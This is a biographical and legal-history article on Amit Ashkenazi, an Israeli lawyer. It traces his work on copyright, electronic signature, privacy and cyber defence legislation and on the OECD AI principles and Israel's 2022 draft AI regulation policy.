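# Amit Ashkenazi: his career in Israeli cyber law and AI policy

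## Government lawyer on technology and privacy, 2002 to 2014

Amit Ashkenazi is an Israeli lawyer who spent about twenty years in government writing and interpreting the rules for digital technology. He started in the Ministry of Justice, then ran the legal department of the data protection authority. From 2014 to 2022 he was legal adviser to the Israel National Cyber Directorate (INCD), the agency in the Prime Minister's Office that defends the country's civilian networks. He has also advised the science ministry on AI regulation and taught at three universities, according to Tel Aviv University's *Adv. Amit Ashkenazi*, the fullest of his published biographies.

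Ashkenazi's career matters for Israeli cyber and AI law because the state has often worked in these fields without a dedicated statute, and much then depends on what an agency's own lawyer thinks it may do. After a cyberattack on the insurer Shirbit, Bob pointed out in the Jerusalem Post article *With no cyber law, can gov’t stop Shirbit-style cyberattacks?* that no act of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, let the state impose specific security standards on private companies.

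Most public information about his early years comes from short biographies, which speakers usually supply themselves, and from the minutes of Knesset committees, where he spoke for the government. None of the biographies lists his law degrees or the date he was admitted to the bar.

### Legal advisers, resolutions and laws

The legal adviser to an Israeli ministry or agency advises it on what it may lawfully do, drafts its legislation and defends the drafts before Knesset committees. Throughout Ashkenazi's time in government, these advisers worked inside their ministries but answered to the Attorney General on questions of law. The Attorney General's interpretation bound the executive unless a court ruled otherwise. The Attorney General exercises part of this control through written guidelines. Barnea Jaffa Lande's *Israel’s Attorney General Guideline to Advance Transition to Digital Services*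 describes one that Attorney General Avichai Mandelblit addressed to the ministries' legal counsels on moving public services online, with arrangements for digital signatures and remote identification.

A government resolution is a cabinet decision. It directs the executive and can create an agency or assign it tasks, but it cannot by itself place a duty on a private company. That requires a law, which takes longer. The responsible ministry first publishes a draft of the bill, called a law memorandum, for public comment. The comments go to the ministry's lawyers. For example, the Israel Democracy Institute addressed *תזכיר חוק שירות הביטחון הכללי (התשפ"ד–2023)* (2024), its response to a memorandum on the Shin Bet, the internal security service, to the legal adviser of the Prime Minister's Office. Ministers then approve a bill, and the full Knesset votes on it in a first reading. Next, a committee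 goes through the text clause by clause. A privacy bill reached that stage in February 2022, a few weeks after its first reading, according to Ravia and Hammer's *Israeli Knesset Commences Deliberations on an Amended Protection of Privacy Law* (2022). The second and third readings follow, on the clauses and then on the whole bill. Ministers may fill in the details later through regulations, some of which need a committee's approval.

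### Copyright and electronic documents

Ashkenazi's first post was on the private law side of the Ministry of Justice's legislation and legal counsel department. Tel Aviv University lists his subjects there as electronic commerce, e-government and copyright. His biography for Cyber Week, a conference in Tel Aviv, adds electronic signatures and dates his work on law and technology from 2002. The earliest trace of him in the Knesset's minutes is from the same year. *פרוטוקול מס' 447 מישיבת ועדת הכלכלה* (2002) records that an "Adv. Amit Ashkenaz" of the Ministry of Justice attended a session on copyright royalties on 1 May 2002. The surname lacks its last letter in Hebrew, but this is probably him. His name is spelled correctly in *פרוטוקול מס' 31 מישיבת ועדת חוקה, חוק ומשפט* (2003), the minutes of a June 2003 session on a copyright order changing the damages a court can award without proof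 of loss.

Copyright also shows how slowly legislation can move. Israel still relied on British legislation from the Mandate period. The ministry published a memorandum for a new law in 1999, received many comments, and issued a redrafted one, *תזכיר חוק זכות-יוצרים, התשס"ד-2003* (2003). The government then published its bill in the official gazette, Reshumot, as *הצעת חוק זכות יוצרים, התשס"ה-2005* (2005). Almost two years later, on 15 May 2007, the Knesset's Economics Committee was still working on it. The committee's minutes, *פרוטוקול מס' 252 מישיבת ועדת הכלכלה* (2007), list Ashkenazi first among the invited participants. The Knesset passed the law that November.

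He had a harder task on 31 May 2006. Finance Ministry officials had built a secure electronic mailbox, the "Safe", through which public bodies could send citizens the equivalent of registered mail. The government wanted to amend the Evidence Ordinance to give this delivery legal force, and had put the amendment in the arrangements bill, the package of economic legislation that accompanies the budget. The Knesset committee's minutes, *פרוטוקול מס' 3 מישיבת ועדת החוקה, חוק ומשפט* (2006), mostly record members' anger at this. One of the committee's legal advisers thought the scheme desirable but the legislative process too hasty, since people who receive registered mail can face sanctions as a result.

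Ashkenazi told the committee that he had followed technology legislation for five years and saw nothing underhand in the substance. He said banks and insurers already dealt with the public electronically, and nobody had asked the legislature to approve those dealings or checked that they were valid. The state, by contrast, was asking for a statute before even starting a pilot, and the scheme could not start until the committee had approved regulations to protect users. He presented this as a strong example of the principle of legality, the rule that government may act only where the law permits.

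Haim Ravia, who represented a commercial electronic mail company, argued that because the service was voluntary and every user had to agree to it anyway, signed consent would be enough and the pilot needed no amendment. Ashkenazi asked in reply whether the state should then behave like the banks. He evidently thought that consent might be enough between a bank and its customer but was a poor substitute for legislation when the state sent the notices.

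Ashkenazi said less about the choice of the arrangements bill. Matan Vilnai, a committee member, asked whether the Ministry of Justice really considered it the proper way to advance such a matter. Ashkenazi said it did, and Vilnai retorted that in that case it was not a ministry of justice. The exchange is weak evidence of Ashkenazi's own opinion, since he was there to state the ministry's view and had just conceded that the ministry was itself involved in the arrangements bill.

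A debate on the electronic commerce bill on 4 June 2008 gives a better idea of how he thought about legislation. The bill dealt, among other things, with legal requirements of "writing", which had traditionally meant paper. Michael Eitan, who chaired the subcommittee, complained that powers of attorney had little to do with commerce and that the bill should also cover citizens' dealings with government. Tamar Kalhora, the ministry lawyer presenting it, replied that e-government was being handled separately and asked Ashkenazi to explain. According to the Knesset's *פרוטוקול מס' 2 מישיבת ועדת משנה של ועדת המדע והטכנולוגיה* (2008), he suggested that the committee settle the contents first and choose the title and purpose clause at the end, when it would know what it had enacted, and Eitan agreed.

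Ashkenazi based the procedural suggestion on his view that the law should first define an electronic document. He said that writing and signature are distinct legal requirements, and not every document needs a signature. He wanted the bill to serve as a dictionary for later legislation, as the Interpretation Law does by defining "writing" for all legislation. The rules on electronic reporting to the stock exchange and on lawyers' electronic filings in court already used the same basic elements. He was less optimistic that technology would improve public services. He told Eitan that the officials behind the computers were the same ones citizens could not find when they came to the office in person, and that putting a service online did not always help unless the office also reorganised.

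### Head of the legal department at ILITA

Kalhora had introduced him that day as an employee of the Israeli Law, Information and Technology Authority (ILITA) and as registrar of electronic signatures. A year earlier, at the copyright session of 15 May 2007, he was still in the legislation and counsel department, so he joined ILITA between those two dates.

The cabinet created ILITA, Israel's data protection authority, by government resolution in 2006. The new body, inside the Ministry of Justice, brought together the registrar of databases under the Protection of Privacy Law of 1981 and the registrars of certification authorities and credit data services. It is now called the Privacy Protection Authority. Both names appear in the Knesset's *פרוטוקול מס' 482 מישיבת ועדת החוקה, חוק ומשפט* (2017), where the head of the Privacy Protection Authority comes to discuss a report on ILITA's work.

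Tel Aviv University says Ashkenazi "set up and led" the legal department, with responsibility for legal opinions, legislation and international legal relations. The Knesset minutes for 1 June 2010, *פרוטוקול מס' 203 מישיבת ועדת החוקה, חוק ומשפט* (2010), list him as ILITA's legal adviser but do not confirm that he founded the department. The Constitution Committee was considering regulations on administrative fines for breaches of privacy. Rivki Dvash, who headed registration and supervision, also attended.

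Ashkenazi was also a regulator. He kept the official registry of certification authorities, which the *Electronic Signature Law, 5761* (2001) defines as registered bodies that issue electronic certificates tying a signature to its owner. In January 2010 the Knesset's science committee was debating an amendment that would make these authorities separate their certification work from their other business. ComSign, one of the companies concerned, wanted to know whether that meant using different staff, rooms or computers.

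In the Knesset's *פרוטוקול מס' 30 מישיבת ועדת המדע והטכנולוגיה* (2010), Ashkenazi declined to list the cases in advance. When technical systems mix, he said, each exposes the other to risk and human error, and he had already seen signs of this at ComSign. But companies differ, and an instruction that suited one might be useless for another, so he wanted the statute to state the principle and leave its application to the registrar. He accepted that any such instruction interfered with a company's freedom of occupation, and said it therefore had to be reasonable and proportionate, and that he would have to tie it to a requirement of the law.

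This did not reassure ComSign's lawyer. The same bill let the registrar impose a financial sanction of 70,000 shekels, so the official who decided what the principle meant could also penalise a company for getting it wrong. The chairman, Meir Sheetrit, replied that a company could ask beforehand. Ashkenazi agreed, having earlier described a "regulatory dialogue" in which a business presents its system and the two sides debate it. That is a fair answer for a handful of companies that the registrar knows by name, but it would work less well in a large market, and it leaves the company dependent on the official's good sense. Sheetrit kept the general wording but confined it to the authority's "technological activity". The Knesset passed the amendment that year as *חוק חתימה אלקטרונית (תיקון מס' 2 והוראת שעה), התש"ע-2010* (2010), which also adapted the registration rules for the state and for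 corporations set up by statute.

The clearest account of his privacy work is the programme for a Privacy Laws & Business conference, *Integrating privacy into your compliance programme in Israel* (2010). Ashkenazi gave two talks there in October 2010. In the first, he set out a plan to replace database registration with an "information management framework". Registration dates from a time when personal data was held on a few large computers that the state could hope to list. The framework would make organisations accountable for how they managed the information they held.

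The second talk was about sending personal data abroad. European law relied mainly on the protection available at the destination, or on a contract that made up for its absence. The Canadian approach holds the exporting organisation responsible for the data wherever it goes. ILITA proposed a position between the two. The programme promised a timetable for both reforms but includes no draft text, so it is hard to tell how close the proposal was to either approach.

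In a set of slides from the same post, *Protecting Traditional Knowledge through IP*, Ashkenazi used privacy law to approach traditional knowledge, the inherited know-how of indigenous and local communities. He described privacy as a constitutional right, part of the protection of dignity and autonomy, and then raised several questions that the slides leave open. He asked what happens when something of this kind becomes property and enters a market, whether that market is fair, and what "informed consent" amounts to there. He also borrowed the moral right from copyright, an author's personal claim to a work, and asked whether a right that its holder can neither sell nor waive might be a better model.

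### The EU adequacy process

The European Union restricts the export of personal data. In an adequacy decision, the European Commission finds that a country outside the EU protects such data well enough for it to flow there freely. Without one, a European company needs special contracts or another legal ground for each kind of transfer. Israel had many technology firms, so a decision was worth seeking.

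Israel's case came under the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive. The Commission first examined the country's law and practice. The Article 29 Working Party, which represented the national data protection authorities, then gave a favourable opinion in December 2009. A committee of member state representatives voted on the Commission's draft decision, and the European Parliament could object within a set period that the Commission was exceeding its powers. The Commission then adopted the decision.

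Israel's rules could differ from European law, but Israel had to show that they covered the essentials: organisations should use data only for the purpose they collected it for, keep it secure, let people see and correct it, and not pass it on to countries with weaker protection. Israel also had to show that the rules worked in practice, with an independent supervisor and a remedy for people whose rights an organisation had infringed. Much of this second requirement depended on ILITA, which was only a few years old.

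The Commission published its decision on 31 January 2011. It covers only automated transfers and data that Israeli recipients process by automated means, as the lawyer Dan Or-Hof reported in InfoLawGroup's *Insights on ILITA*. It excludes paper files because Israel's database rules dealt with computerised information.

The evidence for Ashkenazi's part in this is one sentence in the OECD's *Amit Ashkenazi*, a speaker's biography from his INCD years. It says he led the drafting of new privacy laws and regulations at the authority and represented Israel in the adequacy process. It does not name any of the laws or call him the head of the delegation.

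Little of whatever he drafted became statute while he was there. His former colleague Dvash (2021) wrote in *Review of the Israeli Protection of Privacy Bill (Amendment 14), 2021* that the privacy law had seen no major amendment since 1996. The Knesset did approve the data security regulations that ILITA was already proposing in 2010, but not until 2017, three years after he had left for the cyber agency.

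The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, widened the gap between Israeli and European law, as Dvash noted, and the Commission had to review its older adequacy decisions. Aridor Hershkovitz (2019) explained in *הצעת חוק הגנת הפרטיות, התשע"ט-2019* that EU law does not itself regulate the member states' security services, but that after the EU court's *Schrems* ruling an adequacy review had to weigh how a foreign country's security bodies handle personal data. Israel issued special regulations in 2023 for data arriving from Europe, and in January 2024 the Commission left its adequacy decision on Israel in place.

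The larger reform came that August, when the Knesset passed Amendment 13 to the privacy law. Among other changes, it ended the duty to register most private databases, fourteen years after Ashkenazi had told a conference of compliance lawyers that registration should be abolished. *Reforming Privacy Law in Israel* (Aridor Hershkovitz, 2026) covers the gaps that remain in the law.

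## Legal adviser to Israel's cyber agency, 2014 to 2022

Tel Aviv University and Cyber Week both say Ashkenazi's post at the INCD began in 2014, although the cabinet did not create the INCD in its present form until December 2017.

### From bureau to directorate

Before 2011 the state protected only its most sensitive civilian computer systems. In 2002 a ministerial committee decided which systems counted as critical, meaning that an attack on them could kill people or do very serious economic damage. The Shin Bet told the operators of those systems how to secure them, but other companies had no equivalent guidance.

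The cabinet built the new agency in stages, and the Council of Europe's profile of Israel lists the main decisions. Resolution 3611 of 7 August 2011 set up the National Cyber Bureau in the Prime Minister's Office to advise on policy and coordinate it. The cabinet passed Resolutions 2443 and 2444 on 15 February 2015. Resolution 2443 dealt with regulation and relied on cyber units inside the ministries that already supervised each field. Resolution 2444 created a second body, the National Cyber Authority, to deal with attacks as they happened, and provided for a national emergency response team (CERT), which takes reports of attacks and helps the victims.

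The authority started work in 2016 and the CERT in 2017. By then the bureau and the authority were hindering each other's work, according to *Persistent Aggrandizement?* (2020), a study of Israel's cyber defences by the legal scholar Elena Chachko. Resolution 3270 of 17 December 2017 merged the two bodies into the INCD.

The name "National Cyber Directorate" was in use before the merger. The Knesset's *פרוטוקול מס' 104 מישיבת ועדת החוץ והביטחון* (2016), the minutes of a July committee session, lists Eviatar Matania as head of the National Cyber Directorate and Baruch Carmeli as head of the authority. Only the bureau existed in 2014, so Ashkenazi presumably started there, though his biographies use the later name for all eight years.

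That committee session concerned the only part of the agency's work that the Knesset put into law. In August 2016 the Knesset passed a temporary amendment that moved responsibility for guiding critical infrastructure, except telecommunications companies, from the Shin Bet to the new authority. For the rest of the economy, the agency had only the resolutions to rely on and could not compel anyone.

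Ashkenazi's department advised on all the agency's operations, including its responses to attacks, and was in charge of developing new cyber legislation, according to his OECD biography. During these years he also worked on the OECD's principles for artificial intelligence. Israel Defense's *Adapting the Present to the Future* describes the original plan for the cyber law, which gave the drafting jointly to the bureau, the lawyers of the Prime Minister's Office and the Ministry of Justice. The drafts he worked on are therefore government texts, and an interview from late 2020 is better evidence of his own views.

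### Help by consent

Bob, a reporter for The Jerusalem Post, published the interview in December 2020, just after the attack on Shirbit. Ashkenazi said the agency had been entering private networks with their owners' permission since the 2015 resolutions. "We did this with the attorney-general's consent, without a law," he said. The explanatory notes to the government's law memorandum, *תזכיר חוק הגנת הסייבר ומערך הסייבר הלאומי, התשע"ח-2018* (2018), support his account, referring to a legal framework for the CERT that the agency had agreed with the Attorney General.

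In practice, the INCD contacted companies, explained the threat and offered to help. It had standard legal documents ready to reassure the companies' lawyers. Ashkenazi said dozens of incidents could have become major ones without this help.

He had taken a stricter position on consent in 2006, when he told a Knesset committee that the state should have a statute before it sent citizens binding notices through an electronic mailbox. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a mailbox notice could change a person's legal position by starting a deadline, whereas a company that accepts help with malware takes on no new duty. But the company's network also holds data about customers and employees, who have not been asked for their consent. Ashkenazi said the INCD collected private information only with a specific legal basis and the consent of the individuals or of others whose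 consent was needed, and that an organisation could sometimes consent on an individual's behalf. He did not say when, so it is unclear when a company's consent would cover its customers and employees.

The 2018 notes offer a partial defence, describing limits that make the intrusion smaller but do not supply the missing consent. They distinguish purely technical data, such as traffic between a computer and a printer, from technical records that reveal something about a person's behaviour, and both of these from messages between people. Defenders mostly need the technical data, and look at messages only to find malicious code, for instance behind a link that an employee has clicked. According to the notes, the agency deals with the attack and leaves the attacker to other bodies, so it has no reason to gather evidence about anyone.

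Ashkenazi cited WannaCry, the malware that spread around the world in May 2017, as evidence that persuasion worked. He said the agency had published fixes for the relevant weaknesses that February and March and persuaded many companies to install them, and that Israel therefore fared far better than many Western countries. The interview includes no infection figures to support his claim.

### When a company refuses

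Ashkenazi accepted that consent would sometimes fail, and asked what the public would then expect the government to do. He would allow the state to act without consent if critical infrastructure or an essential service was at risk. He would also allow it during a campaign against Israel by a hostile state or another adversary, even if the malware had so far been found only somewhere unimportant.

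Above that threshold, he wanted the INCD to have two levels of power. It would first ask the company for information or direct it to take particular steps. If the company still refused and the agency's staff had to operate the network themselves, with "hands on your keyboard", they would need a court order. He suggested a special administrative court whose judges understood the subject and were available at any hour.

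Suppose the INCD discovers malware in the network of a firm that runs appointment software for clinics, before the firm does. It calls the firm and offers to send a team. If the firm agrees, the team goes in and the matter ends there, as it usually did. If the firm declines, the next step depends on what the malware could do. If a criminal has locked the firm's own accounts and can reach nothing else, the firm is left to deal with it. But if the intruder could get from the firm into the clinics, an essential service is at risk, and the INCD could demand the firm's activity logs and direct it to disconnect a server. The firm's own technicians would do the work. The agency would ask the judge for permission to do it only if they did not or could not.

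In December 2020, only the first of these steps had a clear legal basis for such a firm. Ashkenazi was proposing the others for a future law. But he said it was "very rare" that the agency had to break into someone's system, which suggests it had happened. Bob's article does not explain under what authority.

The special court was meant to be both fast and open. Ashkenazi said going to court would make the process more transparent and that he did not want frequent hearings with only government lawyers in the room. These aims conflict because a judge can take a call in the middle of the night, but the firm may not find a lawyer who understands its network in time.

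### The State Comptroller's criticism

In May 2019 Joseph Shapira, then State Comptroller, had criticised the government for failing to pass a cyber law, and said that its absence hampered the INCD. Ashkenazi told Bob that the criticism was well meant but misplaced. He agreed that a law would make things clearer and simpler, but said the government could achieve much of the same through ministries' existing powers. His example was the Environmental Protection Ministry, which set cyber requirements for companies according to how much hazardous waste they handled.

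The method works on a factory that needs the ministry's permission to operate, but not on the appointment software firm, which has no such ministry above it. Even a regulator with authority over everyone could lack the means to use it. On 7 December 2020, Ashkenazi attended a Knesset science committee session about the Shirbit attack. Ali Kalderon, speaking for Ashkenazi's former agency, the Privacy Protection Authority, told the members that it had about 45 employees for the entire economy and could not fine a company for breaking the privacy law's data security section.

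Later evidence also favours Shapira. *תזכיר חוק הגנת הסייבר הלאומית, התשפ"ו–2026* (Shwartz Altshuler and Aridor Hershkovitz, 2026) notes, citing the INCD's own impact assessment, that only some ministries had working cyber units ten years after Resolution 2443. Private companies that were neither critical infrastructure nor under a ministry with cyber rules had no cyber defence regulator.

### The bills of 2018 and 2021

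The Prime Minister's Office published the first law memorandum on 20 June 2018, as Cahane noted in *The New Israeli Cyber Draft Bill*. In 2017 the heads of the security services had written to the prime minister that an earlier draft gave the cyber authority wide powers without a clear purpose and could seriously harm their own work. The published version did not change the services' powers, and according to Chachko it even let the Shin Bet take over the INCD's powers in cases of terrorism or espionage.

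The procedure in the 2018 memorandum resembles the one Ashkenazi described two years later. INCD staff could demand information from a company and give it directives. They needed either a magistrates' court order or an authorised manager's consent to work inside the company's computers. Before the manager consented, staff had to explain the likely effects and the right to refuse. The company could withdraw its consent later.

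The memorandum went further than the interview. The head of the INCD could act without court approval for up to 24 hours if there was no time to apply and no other way to prevent real harm, but had to report to the Attorney General within six hours. A judge could authorise a sample check of a company's computers without evidence of a particular attack, if there was a real chance of finding one. The INCD would also collect security data in real time from ministries, infrastructure operators and, under certain conditions, telecommunications companies.

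The threshold for action was lower too. The INCD could act when an attack threatened a "vital interest", which covered the national economy, the proper functioning of any organisation that provided services on a significant scale, and any other interest the prime minister added by order. Chachko called this threshold "alarmingly low and easily manipulable". By her account, the American cybersecurity agency could neither give private companies binding directives during an attack nor enter their networks without consent. She accepted that outsiders knew too little about the threat to tell whether Israel needed more.

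Ashkenazi's own threshold would partly answer her objection, since an attack on a large retailer would not qualify unless it involved an adversary's campaign or an essential service. But the threshold still leaves room for interpretation, because the INCD would usually decide whether an intrusion belonged to a hostile campaign, perhaps using intelligence that the company could not see. For such cases, the memorandum let a judge read secret evidence without showing it to the company.

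In February 2021, while Ashkenazi was still legal adviser, the government tried again with a shorter bill that would expire after two years. It said the growth of remote work during the pandemic made the bill urgent. Housen-Couriel, Mimran and Shany (2021), in *Israel's Version of Moving Fast and Breaking Things*, found little reason to put such drastic powers in a temporary law, unless the government hoped to pass it quickly and extend it later. Unlike the 2018 text, the bill did not settle how the INCD would work with the regulators of banking, health and other fields, so a company might receive conflicting instructions.

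They also doubted that the INCD needed compulsory powers, because they had seen no strong evidence that companies refused to cooperate in a crisis. Ashkenazi had practically conceded the point when he told Bob that people almost never resist. He would answer that one refusal can be enough if the company is connected to many others and a capable adversary is already inside. That is a good argument for a narrow emergency power, but it does little to justify sample checks or constant monitoring.

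Two months before the 2021 bill, Ashkenazi had said he did not want a court that mostly heard government lawyers. The bill seems to have departed from that position. Housen-Couriel and colleagues objected that it let the INCD obtain a court order without the company present. The 2018 memorandum had permitted this only if the company had received a proper summons and stayed away.

His position is weakest on liability. Under the 2021 bill, the INCD could enter a company's servers at the company's expense and without accepting liability for the result. The 2018 text had protected INCD staff from civil and criminal liability for reasonable acts in good faith. Some protection makes sense, because staff who feared a lawsuit over every command would be slow to act. But Ashkenazi did not say who should bear the loss if they shut down a healthy system by mistake.

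His court would also have done little for general oversight, because it would see only the cases in which a company refused. The 2018 memorandum provided for an internal privacy inspector and an outside committee headed by a retired judge or another senior lawyer. The prime minister, who would also be the minister in charge of the INCD, would appoint that committee and receive its reports. Chachko thought this closeness to the prime minister left the agency open to political use and wanted stronger checks, including by parliament.

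Her worry about parliament was reasonable. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel audit flags cyber gaps, urges national action to strengthen security* reported in June 2026 that the INCD had failed to submit its required half-yearly reports on the protection of computer systems between 2020 and June 2025. The reports were due to the prime minister and the chair of the Knesset's Foreign Affairs and Defense Committee, among others. Ashkenazi was at the agency for the first part of that period, but the newspaper does not connect the lapse with the legal department.

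### The law after he left

Neither bill had become law when Ashkenazi left in 2022. In mid-November 2023, during the war that began on 7 October, hackers broke into Signature-IT, which hosted websites and online shops. The sectoral method had not covered this kind of company. The damage spread to Signature-IT's customers, including large retailers and the state archive.

On 27 November the cabinet approved emergency regulations for hosting and digital service providers, and in December the Knesset replaced them with a temporary law. The Israel Democracy Institute's *הצעת חוק התמודדות עם תקיפות סייבר חמורות במגזר השירותים הדיגיטליים ושירותי האחסון* (2023) describes the bill. A provider facing a severe attack could first explain its response, or declare that it met a recognised security standard. Officials could give it directives only if that failed, and only after hearing its objections.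 The provider could then appeal to the administrative court. The institute found this balanced, but disliked that the INCD and the Shin Bet held the same powers over the same companies.

The government later resorted to emergency regulations again, and Calcalist's *Israel expands cyber powers amid rising threats* reported that ministers approved them in a WhatsApp group.

A new law memorandum came out on 22 January 2026. *Israel Publishes Draft Bill on National Cyber Protection* (Ravia and Hammer, 2026) counts it as the government's third attempt in recent years. It focuses on "essential organisations", including hospitals, telecommunications providers with at least 200,000 subscribers and towns of 90,000 or more residents. These organisations would have to maintain a basic level of defence and report significant attacks. The law firm Gornitzky (2026) explains these as attacks that disrupt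 a service or could do so.

This text keeps several of the ideas in Ashkenazi's interview. In a severe attack, officials may first give the organisation a reasonable time to find and contain the problem, and they issue binding instructions only if it does not act properly, according to a summary published by Chambers. Government bodies do not get this grace period. Ministries continue to supervise their own fields, under the INCD's professional guidance. Shwartz Altshuler and Aridor Hershkovitz call this "managed decentralised" regulation and prefer it to the 2018 memorandum, which they thought would have made the INCD a super-regulator.

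The biggest change is that essential organisations would have duties before any attack, whether or not they consent, and face fines for neglecting them. Ashkenazi had defended a system in which most companies could decline the state's help and had no obligations to it before an attack. The Chambers summary doesn't mention a court order or a special court, but it is a short outline for clients and may leave them out.

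None of this shows that the 2026 text is his work. Resolution 2443 had already provided for regulation through the ministries, and the 2018 memorandum, which had several agencies behind it, included the graded powers before he described them to a newspaper. By December 2023, Liat Gorfinkel was the INCD's legal adviser. The explanatory notes to the bill, Reshumot's *הצעת חוק הגנת הסייבר הלאומית, התשפ"ו-2026* (2026), cite European legislation and the lessons of the recent wars.

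The government published that bill on 27 May 2026. It passed its first reading on 8 June with no votes against and was due to go next to the Foreign Affairs and Defense Committee, according to The Jerusalem Post's *National Cyber Defense Bill passes first reading during war with Iran*. Yossi Karadi, the head of the INCD, had hoped the bill would pass at least its first reading before the elections set for October. The next Knesset can continue with a bill that has passed this stage instead of starting again. Before the vote, The Jerusalem Post had written that the law was unlikely to be finished before 2027, and there was no public sign of a second or third reading by early December 2026.

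## Work on AI policy and standards, 2019 to 2023

Ashkenazi began working on AI policy while still at the INCD. In 2019 he represented the Israeli government in the drafting of a recommendation on AI by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, according to his OECD biography. The OECD adopted the recommendation that May.

### The OECD Recommendation

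The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. It is not legally binding, but countries that adhere to it make a political commitment to promote it. Countries outside the OECD may also adhere.

It sets out five principles. AI should benefit people and the planet. Those who build or run it should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including privacy and equality. They should be open about their systems, so that people know when they are dealing with AI, can understand a result and can challenge one that harms them. Systems should be robust, secure and safe throughout their working life, and those who build or run them should be accountable for how they work. It also makes five recommendations to governments, such as paying for research and letting companies test systems in a controlled setting.

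In May 2018 the OECD's Committee on Digital Economy Policy agreed to form an expert group (AIGO). More than fifty people from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and civil society met four times between September 2018 and February 2019, in Paris, Cambridge (Massachusetts) and Dubai, and proposed principles. The committee, where member governments sit, used the group's final paper to develop a draft recommendation. It approved the draft at a special meeting on 14 and 15 March 2019, and the OECD's Council adopted it at ministerial level on 22 May. The OECD revised the recommendation in November 2023.

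Ashkenazi does not appear in the OECD list of the expert group's participants, which includes delegates from more than twenty countries but none from the Israeli government. Dudu Mimran of Telekom Innovation Laboratories Israel took part as an invited expert. A government representative would more naturally have worked in the committee, but Ashkenazi's biography does not name the body, so it is unclear whether he did. *Harnessing Innovation* (Ben-Israel, Matania and Friedman, 2020) confirms that Israeli representatives were active in the drafting but does not name them.

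Their paper also summarises an earlier Israeli attempt to decide how to regulate AI. A working group under Karine Nahon, part of a national initiative that the prime minister had launched in 2018, matched the type of rule to the level of risk. The group considered dedicated legislation suitable mainly for medium and high risks, and self-regulation suitable for low risks and for high risks where the technology changed too fast for the legislature. It warned that self-regulation lacked a reliable means of enforcement and favoured strong players. The group's six authors include an "Ashkenazi A.", but the initial alone does not establish that this is Amit Ashkenazi.

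### The draft policy of October 2022

In August 2021 the cabinet made the minister of innovation, science and technology responsible for AI policy. In Government Resolution 212, it told the minister to take account of internationally accepted principles, such as the OECD's. Ashkenazi left the INCD in 2022 and became a consultant to the ministry. Cyber Week dates his consulting work to 2022 and 2023 and describes him as one of the drafters of the draft policy.

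On 30 October 2022, the minister, Orit Farkash-Hacohen, released the draft for public comment as *מדיניות רגולציה ואתיקה בתחום הבינה המלאכותית בישראל*. The acknowledgements credit Ashkenazi with a central part in writing it. Tom Dan, a deputy director general at the ministry, and Yosef Gedalyahu of the Ministry of Justice's economic law department coordinated the work. Two other government lawyers, Dani Horin and Yuval Roitman, followed the work closely.

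About twenty more people helped with the 2023 policy, including Tamar Kalhora, who had presented the electronic commerce bill in 2008, and Reuven Eidelman, who oversaw the writing of the privacy guidelines, according to the OECD's *Reuven Eidelman*. Eidelman heads the legal department of the Privacy Protection Authority, the post Ashkenazi held when the authority was still called ILITA. The policy was the minister's, and because so many people contributed, outsiders can't tell which passages Ashkenazi wrote.

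The central decision was not to promote a horizontal law on AI "at this stage". Each sectoral regulator would examine how the companies in its field used AI and whether they needed new rules. To keep the regulators consistent, the draft gave them a common approach:

- fit any rule to the risk of the particular use;
- stay close to what other developed countries and international organisations do;
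- prefer soft regulatory tools, such as ethical principles, voluntary standards and self-regulation;
- introduce rules gradually, with pilots and "sandboxes", where a company tries out a product under supervision with some requirements relaxed;
- consult industry, academics and civil society.

The drafters reasoned that AI often develops faster than regulators can write rules, and that the risks of its uses vary too much to regulate them all the same way. They also wanted to avoid requirements unique to Israel that could keep foreign systems out. Existing law on privacy, discrimination, contracts, consumer protection and negligence would continue to apply.

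The draft's six ethical principles are the OECD's five with adjustments. Equality and the prevention of discrimination became a separate principle, and the first principle, on growth, gained a reference to Israeli leadership in innovation. The Israel Tech Policy Institute's *Israel's New AI Policy* later said that this was closer to a goal than to an ethical principle. More importantly, the OECD's transparency principle calls for people to be able to challenge a harmful result, while the Israeli one mentions only notice and explanation. None of the six has legal status, and the drafters specified that they were not a tool for interpreting the law.

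Ashkenazi had defended a similar division of labour among ministries for cyber security in 2020, so he was probably comfortable with the sectoral approach. It was not necessarily his idea, since Britain had published a similar plan for AI in July 2022.

### A loan application under the policy

The draft mentions credit scoring as a common use of AI. It also notes the danger that an address can act as a proxy for ethnic or social group. For example, a bank's model with no information about a loan applicant's ethnic origin could still give her a low score because of her postcode, when most people in her neighbourhood belong to one minority.

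Under a horizontal law, the bank would have duties because it used AI to make a decision about a person, and the woman would have the same protection if she were applying for a job. The Israel Democracy Institute gave examples of what such a law could require in every field: registering the system, explaining how it makes decisions about consumers, and telling people that they are dealing with a machine. It also cited a bill in the US Congress under which one agency, the Federal Trade Commission, would have required impact assessments across the economy.

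Under the Israeli policy, the banking supervisor would first find out how banks use these models, assess the risk to applicants and decide whether existing law was enough. If it was not, the supervisor might recommend that banks test their models for bias and explain refusals, and make this compulsory only if the recommendation failed. Until then, the woman would have whatever rights she already had under privacy and discrimination law. She could not enforce the ethical principles.

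A banking supervisor understands lending and can design a better test for bias than a legislature writing rules for every industry. But lenders that are not banks come under another regulator, which may have stricter rules for the same model or none at all.

Israel's financial regulators eventually took up the subject. Their presentation of an interministerial team's final report on AI in finance shows that the report covers bank credit as a separate topic and has general chapters on explainability, disclosure and discrimination. A forum at Reichman University discussed the report in January 2026, more than three years after the draft policy.

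### The Israel Democracy Institute's objections

Tehilla Shwartz Altshuler, Amir Cahane and two colleagues responded to the draft on 24 December 2022 in an opinion for the Israel Democracy Institute. They praised the draft's survey of the field but thought soft regulation alone was not enough.

They argued that voluntary principles work when they coincide with a company's commercial interest. Most companies want a reliable product anyway, but a credit scoring company whose model is a "black box" may have little reason to stop it from discriminating. They also pointed to facial recognition, where several large technology companies had announced voluntary limits but Clearview AI kept selling its product.

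They also found a problem in the draft's plan. A sandbox is attractive because it relieves a company of rules that would otherwise apply, so companies have less reason to enter one if there are no binding rules on AI. This is a good point about new kinds of product, but it is weaker for banking or medicine, where companies already have plenty of rules from which they might want relief.

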